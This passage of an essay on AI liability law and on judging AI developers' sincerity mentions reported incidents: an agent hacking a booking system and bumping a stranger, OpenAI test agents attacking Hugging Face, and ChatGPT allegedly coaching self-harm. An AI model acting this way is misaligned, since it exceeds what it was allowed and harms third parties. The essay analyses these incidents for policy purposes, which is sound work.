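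It would, however, settle who pays. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. The model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that set up the agent and the user could all bear some responsibility for such an incident. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) found that the administration was relying on liability although few precedents existed for dividing it. The institute's bill would put strict liability on the developer alone. A bank that carelessly gave an agent access to its accounts would then face less legal risk, though it could still be sued for negligence.

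In October, Kahn reported three objections to strict liability: it might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The second seems right if the rule resembles the institute's, because a developer that gives away a model earns little from each user but would carry the risk of what they all did with it. The third is more speculative, because a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes might do their work itself, but it could also charge them more or inspect how they use the model.

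Around the same time, senators of both parties pressed for criminal as well as civil liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. The threat of prison could deter executives even if their company couldn't pay damages, though they could be prosecuted only if the catastrophe left people alive to do it.

The European Union's strict liability for software begins on 9 December 2026, and Constantin compares it to the system that Sacks prefers. Victims will still have to show that the software was defective, which the institute's bill would not require. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left after the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. For example, Europeans are debating who should pay for harm that a system does during testing, before it is sold. OpenAI was testing its agents internally when they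 attacked Hugging Face, so rules about defective products may not cover the incident that most alarmed Amodei. The new rules also don't ensure that a bankrupt developer can pay its victims.

### Making rivals share the bill

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when one frontier developer can't pay for a catastrophe, the others should pay the rest. The proposal is based on the American funds through which insurers cover a failed insurer's policies. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, and the others would normally pay only after the responsible developer had run out of money. This would give rival developers a reason to watch each other and share safety research.

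Five developers with $500 billion each could together pay $2.5 trillion, a quarter of the harm in the example. They might have much less after a real disaster, because investors would probably pull out of all of them at once. Friedman notes that one estimate put the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion. He also recognizes that his plan depends on effective liability law, because the other developers owe nothing unless a court first finds one developer liable.

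Shared liability would do more if combined with Weil's plan. If a near miss cost $1 trillion, the developer responsible would pay $500 billion and four rivals would pay $125 billion each. The developer responsible would still lose no more than $500 billion, so it would take the same precautions. But its rivals would have a large stake in making it take better ones, if they could see what it was doing and had some power over it.

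The formula for dividing the cost could weaken this pressure. Friedman suggests estimating risk from computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one.

### Suing before the harm

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, works even against a company that could never pay damages. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for one against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. In *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic*, they want the court to bar these companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on that date, and to stop AI from running research into more capable AI on its own (Hetzscholdt, *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, 2026). They rely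 on California's law against unfair business practices and also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. By 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

The plaintiffs first need standing, the right to bring the case. Under this California law, private plaintiffs have standing only if they have lost money or property because of the unfair practice, and fear of a future catastrophe is not such a loss. But in 2023 the state's supreme court let a doctors' association sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The four nonprofits could try to show that their own staff have similarly spent time responding to AI companies' practices.

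The nonprofits must also persuade a judge that the harm is imminent enough to justify an order now. Courts are reluctant to forbid something over merely possible harm. The break-ins have already happened, and a judge might well order the companies to prevent more of them. It is much harder to show that only a freeze on all stronger models will prevent a catastrophe. To help show this, the nonprofits quote the executives' own warnings, which would make it awkward for the companies to tell the court that the danger is imaginary. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but the case for this particular injunction much weaker. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that, in September, lawyers were also doubtful about suits of this kind.

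States are in a better position, because an attorney general who enforces a consumer law usually doesn't have to show a personal loss. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children and in September asked the judge to stop it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In October, eight more states sued, claiming that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure the models are aligned with human values. These states can point to people who have already been hurt, but would still have to explain why those injuries justify an order about self-improving AI.

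If any of these suits succeeded, a judge would have to decide which models were too capable and check that the companies obeyed. A regulator would do much the same job, probably with more technical staff.

### What the argument supports

The argument about irreversible errors supports supplementing liability with rules that apply before any harm occurs. Some of the best replies to the argument are themselves rules of this kind. A company would have to pay Trout's fee or buy Weil's insurance before it could train a model. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that tort law should merely fill gaps until regulation arrives. But he also says that if near misses prove unlikely, governments may need to consider an approval system like the one for medicines.

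How strict the rules should be depends on how likely the disaster is. In the example, a rule requiring the $20 billion precaution would prevent $50 billion of expected harm. If the risk were a tenth as large, the rule would prevent only $5 billion and would not be worth its cost. The possibility of an uncompensable accident was enough for City Zero's argument, but a legislature deciding whether to require a safety report or official approval must also consider how likely the accident is.

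The argument also doesn't justify exempting developers from liability for smaller accidents. A developer with $500 billion can pay for a $1 billion accident, and the courts will still be able to make it pay. If Congress capped liability at $20 billion in return for an approval process, the expected liability of the developer facing a 1% risk would fall from $5 billion to at most $200 million. The developer would also have less to fear from a near miss, which may be the only warning anyone gets. A cap might still be worthwhile if it made insurance available or if the approval process worked very well, but its supporters would have to show that separately.

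Antitrust law is a separate issue from whether victims can collect damages. Developers want permission to coordinate because a company that slows down alone may lose to a less careful rival, and that could be a good reason to let them. Friedman thinks existing law would probably allow genuine agreements on safety practices and audits, though he suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An agreement to slow down is riskier. On 18 September, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged deal to slow AI development, which they said would give subscribers less for their money (Vanderpool, 2026). Developers therefore have some reason to worry about antitrust law, but if the government set a limit for all of them, they could obey it without an agreement among themselves.

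## How outsiders can infer belief from words and conduct

A legislature judging how likely a disaster is needs to draw on what developers know. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that developers work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on later ones months ahead. Their warnings may convey some of that knowledge if they are sincere, but are worth very little if they aren't. Outsiders can't directly observe what a chief executive believes, so they have to look at what he says and does, and ask how likely he would be to say and do it under each explanation of his motives.

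### Four explanations

One possibility is sincere belief: the developers think that a mistake could be irreversible, and they act on it.

Developers may also be exaggerating the danger deliberately. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings double as a sales pitch for the technology's extraordinary power. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, thinks they generate press and impress investors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, considers all such theories clearly false, but he distinguishes three of them. The warnings may be meant to advertise the product, distract the press from problems such as plagiarism, or persuade governments to trust only a few big companies with AI. These theories predict different behavior, since a company that wanted to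 impress customers would warn customers, while one that wanted a protected market would focus on legislators.

A motivated belief is one that somebody sincerely holds partly because it is comfortable or profitable. The belief that their product might kill everyone is uncomfortable for AI developers, but it becomes much more comfortable if they add "unless careful people like us build it", because that turns a very well-paid job into a duty. Mowshowitz (2026) comes close to this criticism in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Amodei "has to take this position" that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Alexander points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in technology, so his fear can't have begun as a way to sell Anthropic's models. But that doesn't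 show how he came to think that Anthropic should build them.

The last possibility is a mixed organization, in which researchers believe the warnings while the sales or legal department uses them. Alexander retells a *New Yorker* story about OpenAI in 2017, when Amodei worked there and had hired Page Hedley as a policy and ethics adviser. Hedley told executives how the company might avert a catastrophic arms race by building a coalition of labs. He recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. This is one person's recollection, but similar meetings could plausibly happen at any company that employs both researchers and people responsible for funding their work.

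A person can also have mixed motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf doesn't think that Altman or Elon Musk believes his own statements.

### What it means for a company to believe something

A company's belief could mean what its chief executive thinks, what most of its staff think, or the assumptions behind its decisions. The last is usually the most useful to outsiders. If every captain in a shipping company fears icebergs, but the timetable leaves no time to slow down for them, the company runs its ships as though there were no icebergs.

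But decisions also depend on what people want. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* cites several sources who say that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, thinks AI could kill everyone and regards superintelligence as the next step in evolution. If so, he might act just as he would if he thought AI was harmless.

It therefore matters whose belief an outsider is testing. When a researcher resigns in protest, outsiders learn a good deal about what she believes, but they learn what the company believes only if her colleagues share her view and have some influence over what the company does.

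### What talk is worth

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it carries no penalty for the speaker when it is false. Listeners can still learn from it. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine that Sally applies to a company with a demanding job and an undemanding one. If able workers would be bored in the undemanding job and others would be overwhelmed in the demanding one, she will tell the truth about her ability and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and nobody can easily check how well she does it, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

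Most speakers' interests partly match their listeners'. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a speaker who knows more than the listener but wants a somewhat different outcome. The speaker can credibly give a broad range for the truth but not an exact figure, because the listener would discount an exact figure and the speaker would then inflate it further. The more similar their preferences are, the more the listener can learn.

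For example, suppose the danger from a new model lies anywhere from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows where. The government wants its response to match the danger. The developer wants a response one point stronger, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals, and both dislike a response that is too weak as much as one that is too strong. The developer can credibly tell the government only whether the danger is below 3 or above it. If it says "low," the government will assume 1.5, the middle of that range. If it says "high," the government will assume 6.5. A developer whose true figure is 3 would like a response of 4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Below 3 it prefers "low" and above 3 it prefers "high," so it tells the truth. A warning therefore raises the government's estimate from 5 to 6.5.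 If the developer wanted a response at least 2.5 points stronger than the government wants, the government could learn nothing from its warning.

The model assumes that the listener knows whether the speaker is exaggerating or understating, but people disagree about which of these AI developers are doing. Marx thinks they exaggerate the danger, while *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* argues that investors, lawyers and regulators push them to play it down as their companies grow. If the second view is right, a legislator who discounts their warnings is correcting in the wrong direction. Farrell and Rabin suggest asking why the speaker would want people to believe what she says, but people also disagree about the developers' motives.

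Lying is riskier in some statements than in others. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to claims that listeners can verify, where a speaker can keep quiet but can't lie. A newspaper interview is close to cheap talk. Testimony under oath and warnings to investors are further along the continuum, because a lie there can lead to prosecution or a lawsuit.

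A statement against the speaker's own interest also carries more weight. American courts usually exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but they make an exception if the speaker is unavailable and the statement was so damaging to him that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that AI regulation should not weaken tort liability and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. This is evidence against the theory that he exaggerates the danger to win legal immunity, but not against the theory that he exaggerates it for marketing. But he wants companies to be liable only if they fail to take reasonable care, which would cost Anthropic much less than strict liability.

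### What a costly act is worth

A costly signal is an act that someone without the belief would find too expensive to imitate. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when observers can learn something from such an act. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart. Each level of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and makes neither more productive. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 levels and 1 to everybody else, the less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education. The more productive workers spend 0.75 to gain 1, so they do. Employers can then tell the workers apart by their education, but only because it costs the less productive workers more. If it cost everyone the same, employers would learn nothing from it, however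 expensive it was.

Safety research is expensive, but a company that feared no catastrophe might pay for it anyway, because customers like models that follow instructions. An employee who gives up shares by quitting provides better evidence of belief. The shares have the same price for everyone, but an employee who thinks the world may end within ten years has less use for retirement savings. Spence also counts psychological costs, and staying in the job would be much more painful for this employee than for a colleague who thinks the danger is nonsense. The two differ less in their willingness to leave if leaving brings fame or a good job elsewhere.

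CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four ways a company can give up or risk something to back a commitment. It can make public promises that it would be punished for breaking. It can spend money in advance on things like testing facilities. It can take on a burden that lasts for years, such as outside verification of its systems. Or it can spend money now that it may recover later, for instance on research into models that people can interpret. A company that didn't fear an irreversible mistake could easily imitate the last, and could imitate the first almost as easily if nobody punished broken promises.

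Signals of belief can also become less informative over time. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard signals are to fake and how perverse incentives change their meaning. Amodei's account of recruiting is an unintended example. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This may make the whole industry safer, but once a practice helps with hiring, companies will adopt it for that reason, and outsiders can no longer use it to tell which companies are worried.

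### Adding up the evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. For sincerity it is

P(evidence if sincere) / P(evidence if not sincere).

Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Every number in this example is invented. An outsider starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a researcher at a frontier developer sincerely believes in the danger. The researcher then gives a public warning. If 60% of believers in her position would do that and 40% of nonbelievers, the warning multiplies the odds by 1.5, making them 1.5 to 1, or a 60% probability that she is sincere. Later she resigns and gives up a fortune in shares. If 10% of believers would do that and 2% of nonbelievers, the odds are multiplied by 5, making them 7.5 to 1, or a probability of about 88%.

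The second multiplication is right only if, among both believers and nonbelievers, those who have warned are no more likely to give up a fortune than those who haven't. That is doubtful, because almost anyone who gives up a fortune over AI will say so in public. If everyone who gives one up also warns, the warning adds no evidence, and the two acts together have a ratio of 5, which makes the probability 83%. The probability is lower still if the two acts go together only among nonbelievers, perhaps because they want to be famous whistleblowers. Then 6% of believers and 2% of nonbelievers do both, so the ratio is 3 and the probability is 75%.

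The same problem is larger with groups. Suppose five colleagues each do something that is twice as likely if they are sincere as if they are not. If they act for independent reasons, the odds that the group is sincere rise from even to 32 to 1, or 97%. If four of them copied the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support work on tools for slowing automated AI development. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss, so the list is much weaker evidence than 1,171 independent opinions would be.

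"Not sincere" also covers three different explanations, and evidence against one may have no bearing on another. Suppose an outsider gives each of the four explanations of a company's warnings a 25% chance, and then a well-known researcher there gives up a fortune. If the chance of that was 10% in a sincere or mixed company, 4% in one with motivated beliefs and 2% in one that exaggerates, the probabilities become about 38% each for sincere and mixed, 15% for motivated beliefs and 8% for exaggeration. Exaggeration now looks unlikely, but the outsider still can't tell a sincere company from a mixed one.

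### Why continuing to build proves little

A popular objection, which Axios phrases as "Then why are you racing to build it?", is that the developers would stop if they really believed their warnings.

A developer that stopped would give outsiders very good evidence that it was sincere. Suppose 10% of sincere developers would stop on their own, and 1% of insincere ones. If outsiders start out thinking a developer is 50% likely to be sincere, seeing it stop should raise that probability to 91%. Seeing it carry on should lower it only to 48%, because most developers of both kinds carry on. If 60% of sincere developers would stop, carrying on would lower it to 29%. The objection that developers who carry on must be insincere is therefore only as strong as the claim that a sincere developer would have no good reason to continue.

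Developers may believe that a mistake would be fatal and still build AI, perhaps because they think they can avoid making one. Airline pilots know that a crash could kill everyone on board, and they still fly. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks very small, so his belief doesn't oblige him to stop.

Their other reason is the race argument, that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful rival. *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" on both companies and countries. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

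The argument for staying in the race works only if rivals would carry on anyway and if staying makes the world safer than leaving would. A developer that stays can set an example or use its influence to improve the rules, but it also makes everyone hurry. Suppose the risk of disaster would be 10% if the developer left, and its good example would lower that by two percentage points if it stayed. It should stay if the extra hurry adds one point, making the risk 9%, but leave if the hurry adds three, making it 11%. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's idea of safety is woefully inadequate, so he considers it a bad bargain to draw other companies into both the safety race and the race to superintelligence. Nobody has measured either effect, so sincere people can disagree about which is larger.

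Fear of a rival also doesn't require developing AI at full speed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, takes the possibility of losing to China seriously, but he would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

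The race argument works well as an excuse for an insincere developer. Making it requires no sacrifice, it sounds responsible, and it is available as long as there is a rival to point to. Sincere and insincere developers will therefore both make it, so outsiders can learn almost nothing from it about whether a developer is sincere.

### What would tell them apart

A developer could say in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe it couldn't build AI safely, "we would stop". Outsiders can't check that promise on its own, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. Outsiders could check a promise to halt training if a model evaded its monitors in more than, say, 1 trial in 100, and to resume only when outside evaluators agreed the fault was gone. An insincere company could make the same promise, but keeping it might be very expensive.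 Outsiders should be suspicious if a company relaxes the limit just as its models approach it, though an honest company might also do this if it found its test was poor.

A company could also offer to stop if its rivals did. If it continues only because of them, it should want an agreement that binds them and welcome inspectors who could show that everyone was keeping it. Amodei calls placing outside evaluators in each company the key step for making such commitments verifiable. Altman said OpenAI would accept them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Karpf is unimpressed, pointing out that banks have supervisors because the government requires them. He expects AI evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the staff around them to end up applying for jobs at the companies they evaluate. A company's acceptance of an inspector it couldn't remove would be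 better evidence of what it believes.

The offer to stop may also be weak evidence of belief. A company loses nothing by making it if it expects a refusal, and a company in the lead might benefit from a freeze that kept everyone in place. Karpf says that Anthropic is winning and that Amodei's proposals all benefit it. Outsiders would learn more if a leading company accepted terms that let its rivals catch up.

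Outsiders would also learn something from what a developer did when competitive pressure eased, because its lead had grown, a rival had paused or a law had slowed everyone. A developer that had raced only reluctantly should then slow down, and one that had feigned reluctance would need another reason to continue. But Amodei gives other reasons for building AI, that it will do great good and that people can build it safely. Those reasons would still apply if he had no rivals, so he could sincerely continue. This test would work better if a developer said beforehand how large a lead would be enough for it to slow down.

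These tests overlap, so a company that passes several of them has not necessarily provided several independent pieces of evidence.

| Test | Sincere belief | Deliberate exaggeration | Motivated belief | Mixed organization | What it separates best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private messages | The same worry as in public | Little worry, or talk about how well the warnings work | The same worry, with few doubts about the company's own role | Worried researchers, unworried sales staff | Exaggeration from the other three |
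| Warnings from before the company had anything to sell | Similar to today's | Rare or milder | Old fear of AI, newer belief that the company must build it | Similar, but mainly from researchers | Exaggeration from sincere belief |
| Warnings to people they might put off, such as investors and recruits | As frank as those to the public | Softer, unless fear helps the sale | Frank, with reassurance about the company | Different from one department to another | Exaggeration from sincere belief |
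| Employees who give up a fortune over the danger | Some | Very few | Few | Some, who often accuse the managers | Exaggeration from sincere belief or a mixed organization |
| Conditions for stopping | Specific, and the company keeps them | Vague, or the company drops them | Specific, but managers reinterpret them when they would bite | Researchers write them and managers overrule them | Sincere belief from the other three |
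| An offer of a joint stop that would cost the company its lead | It accepts if it can verify the deal | It finds an objection | It likes the idea but prefers terms that keep it ahead | Its staff and managers disagree | Sincere belief from the other three |
| Less pressure from rivals | It slows down, if the race was its reason to hurry | It carries on | It finds a new reason to carry on | Researchers ask to slow down and managers refuse | Reluctant racers from everyone else |

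## Public warnings and the marketing explanation

Most outsiders know what AI developers believe only from what they say in public, and many critics think that frightening the public is good for business. They argue that investors will pay a great deal for a machine powerful enough to end civilization. They also argue that fear leads legislators to write rules, and that large companies can afford to follow rules that would ruin small ones.

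Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, thinks the warnings serve as marketing, "intentional or not," though he doesn't accuse anyone of lying. He jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilization can surely "handle some work emails." OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering trillion-dollar stock market listings, and he argues that companies worth that much need to be selling something extraordinary.

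The September warnings came at a convenient time for Anthropic and OpenAI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that both companies needed new capital before their listings and that the midterm elections were close. Experts and former government evaluators told the reporter that the companies seemed to want public favor and the chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models.

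The computer scientist Andrew Ng writes in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that companies training large models have pushed governments to burden their competitors, including those that give models away. If a law required a yearly audit costing $30 million, a start-up with $100 million in revenue would lose almost a third of it. Anthropic would lose a thousandth of its revenue, which was running at a reported $30 billion a year in April 2026, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. But a law can exempt small companies, as California's Senate Bill 53 does, so that only large developers pay.

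Ng also describes how people might come to believe their own exaggerations. Someone makes a mild remark about the danger, receives attention and praise, makes a stronger remark, and then feels obliged to stay consistent with it. Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess. He also has a side in this dispute, since he strongly favors open-source AI.

### Fear in the sales material

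In July 2026, during a World Cup quarterfinal, Anthropic aired a television commercial about the danger. It opens with a burning house. A voice asks who will hit the brakes "if we need to," and the ad cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions." Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, read it as an attempt to present Anthropic as the industry's good guys. Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire.

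Altman had already accused Anthropic of using fear to promote Mythos, as Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports. Anthropic announced the model in April, and it is very good at finding security flaws. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers, so his accusation is no more disinterested than the commercial. Mythos did find previously unknown flaws in decades-old software, and a company could hardly describe that ability accurately without alarming someone.

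A clearer case of exaggeration comes from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's training and failures. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) examines a much-repeated story about GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. OpenAI's system card left out the prompts and human help behind the model's behavior, which made the model seem more independent than it was. The magazine suggests that such stories may be "the best advertising money can't buy," but the omission misled readers whatever OpenAI's reason for it.

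Most companies avoid advertising their products as dangerous. The writer Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers exist. He calls the AI developers' version "doom trolling." His comparison is a good criticism of companies that issue warnings and carry on, but it shows a weakness in the marketing explanation. Ford would never publish such a warning because it would lose customers, so anyone who thinks the warnings sell AI has to explain why AI customers are different.

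Warnings about AI may differ from warnings about truck fires because the intelligence that makes an AI useful could also make it dangerous, whereas a truck's fires have nothing to do with how well it carries a load. But not everyone who sells AI thinks fear is the best pitch. In April, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff in a memo quoted by Platformer that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and that "our positive message will win over time." Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes including efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs.

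Another version of the marketing explanation is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that existential risk was again overshadowing other dangers. She cited military AI, saying "these systems are already used to kill people." Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute made a similar complaint in 2023 about the neglect of biased algorithms, exploited workers and stolen data.

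Shoker's point applies whether the warnings are sincere or cynical, because either kind can take up legislators' limited time. But the September warnings also drew attention to a present harm. Amodei built much of his essay around the attack on Hugging Face, which embarrassed the industry and which a company trying to change the subject would probably have left out. He drew less attention to the military uses that worry Shoker.

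### What they said before they had a product

Altman expressed his fear of AI before he had an AI product to sell, so he can't have invented it to market one. In February 2015, he wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 1* that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen, but less likely to kill everyone. He explained that an AI wouldn't have to be evil to wipe people out. It might do so while pursuing some other goal, much as people kill bacteria when they wash their hands.

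A commercial motive can't be ruled out, even though OpenAI's formal founding was still nearly a year away. By June, Altman was helping to set up the company, and he remarked that AI would probably end the world, but that there would be "great companies" first. As an ambitious man about to raise money for an AI laboratory, he had some reason to persuade people that AI mattered enormously.

Amodei's record is longer. Alexander links to a 62-page transcript of an October 2013 debate about strategy that Amodei had with Yudkowsky and others. In a 2017 podcast, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei worried that organizations would race to build AI and neglect safety. He asked about the newcomers, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" Sacks compared the coordination between competitors in Amodei's 2026 plan to a cartel, but Amodei wanted such coordination years before he had a company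 that could take part in it.

The idea is older than any of these companies. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament that the concerns "go back decades" and that the story that they are a corporate publicity stunt is "demonstrably false," according to the record on openparliament.ca. He acknowledged that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product. He also thought that some of them want to make a lot of money, are frightened of what they are building, and would like someone to stop the race.

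Krueger's history shows that the companies didn't invent the fear, but they could use an existing fear in their marketing as easily as one they had invented. Only a person's own record shows what they believed before they had something to sell, and it can't show what they believe now. Altman, for example, may have been terrified in 2015 and not worried at all by 2024.

### Whether the message changes

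If fear attracts capital, developers should sound most worried when they are raising money. Amodei did the opposite in October 2024, when he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 14,000-word essay about how good life with AI could be. Anthropic was then "in heavy fundraising mode," according to the LessWrong post *AI CEOs are not saying it's dangerous just to hype their...*. In 2026, however, Anthropic sounded more alarmed in the months before its planned listing. Investors may have wanted reassurance in 2024 and awe in 2026, but if the marketing explanation allows for both, it can't predict what a company will say when it next needs money.

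Altman has changed his tone more often. In 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also signed. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported more than 350 signatures. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, called the statement a "coming out" for people who had voiced such fears only in private, while Baker called it "self-serving hype."

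Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman's most recent change came three weeks after he had called for slower development.

| Date | What Altman said or did | Circumstances | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | OpenAI did not exist yet | *Machine intelligence, part 1* |
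| June 2015 | Said AI would probably lead to the end of the world | He was co-founding OpenAI | *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* |
| 2023 | Signed the extinction statement | ChatGPT was less than a year old | Popular Science |
| November 2023 | "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" | OpenAI's board was about to remove him briefly | *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* |
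| September 2024 | Published an essay that mentioned disruption to jobs but not extinction | OpenAI was getting closer to profitability | *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* |
| 2025 | Compared building superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project | He was a guest on a podcast | Platformer |
| April 2026 | Asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" | A man had thrown a firebomb at his house | Platformer |
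| September 2026 | Called for slower development | Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic | ABC7 |
| October 2026 | Said the world "should accept some harm from AI" | He still disagreed with Anthropic about regulation | Stanciuc |

Some of these statements are compatible. The greatest threat to humanity may be unlikely to destroy it, and someone can want slower development while accepting that AI, like cars, will hurt some people. The October remark contradicts the September one only if the harm Altman would accept includes irreversible harm. But a person who thinks AI will probably end the world can't also think that humanity will survive. Altman either changed his mind between 2015 and 2023 or didn't quite mean one of the two remarks, and the first does sound like a joke. His warnings are therefore weaker evidence of a settled belief than Amodei's.

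Other technology executives have stayed calm. *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* collects their remarks up to late 2024. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical." Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped." Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving soon. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training large models, said AI was "no different than how microwaves work." Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so a company can attract capital without raising fears about AI.

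This is evidence against the theory that fear sells AI, because Meta and Amazon would like to sell AI too. It is weaker evidence against the theory that developers want rules that hurt their rivals, because Meta had built its strategy on publishing its models' weights, and strict rules might have stopped it. Zuckerberg also had an older reason to play down the danger. In 2014 he invited Musk to a meeting to ask him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. Outsiders who discount warnings from people who would gain from regulation should also discount reassurance from people who would lose by it.

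### Serious risk or irreversible error

The argument about lawsuits depends on the belief that one mistake could leave nobody able to sue or pay. Many of the warnings are vaguer. The 2023 statement mentions extinction, which is irreversible, but it doesn't explain how AI might cause it or whether people would get several chances to prevent it. A single sentence that hundreds of people will sign probably can't be much more precise. Anthropic's commercial makes no claim. The botnet in Amodei's example would leave many victims able to sue.

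Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was more specific in a 2023 television interview. Asked about the downsides of AI, he said that at some point "humanity loses control of the technology it's developing." The broadcaster's voice-over then explained this as disinformation and fake images, a much smaller worry. Christiano's prediction that people would permanently lose control of a superintelligence cannot be misread that way.

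The early technical paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) also discusses systems that learn by trial and error and may try something with "irrecoverable consequences." A cleaning robot, for example, can experiment with mopping strategies, but it shouldn't try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The paper adds that machines controlling industrial processes could do harm that people "cannot necessarily correct or oversee."

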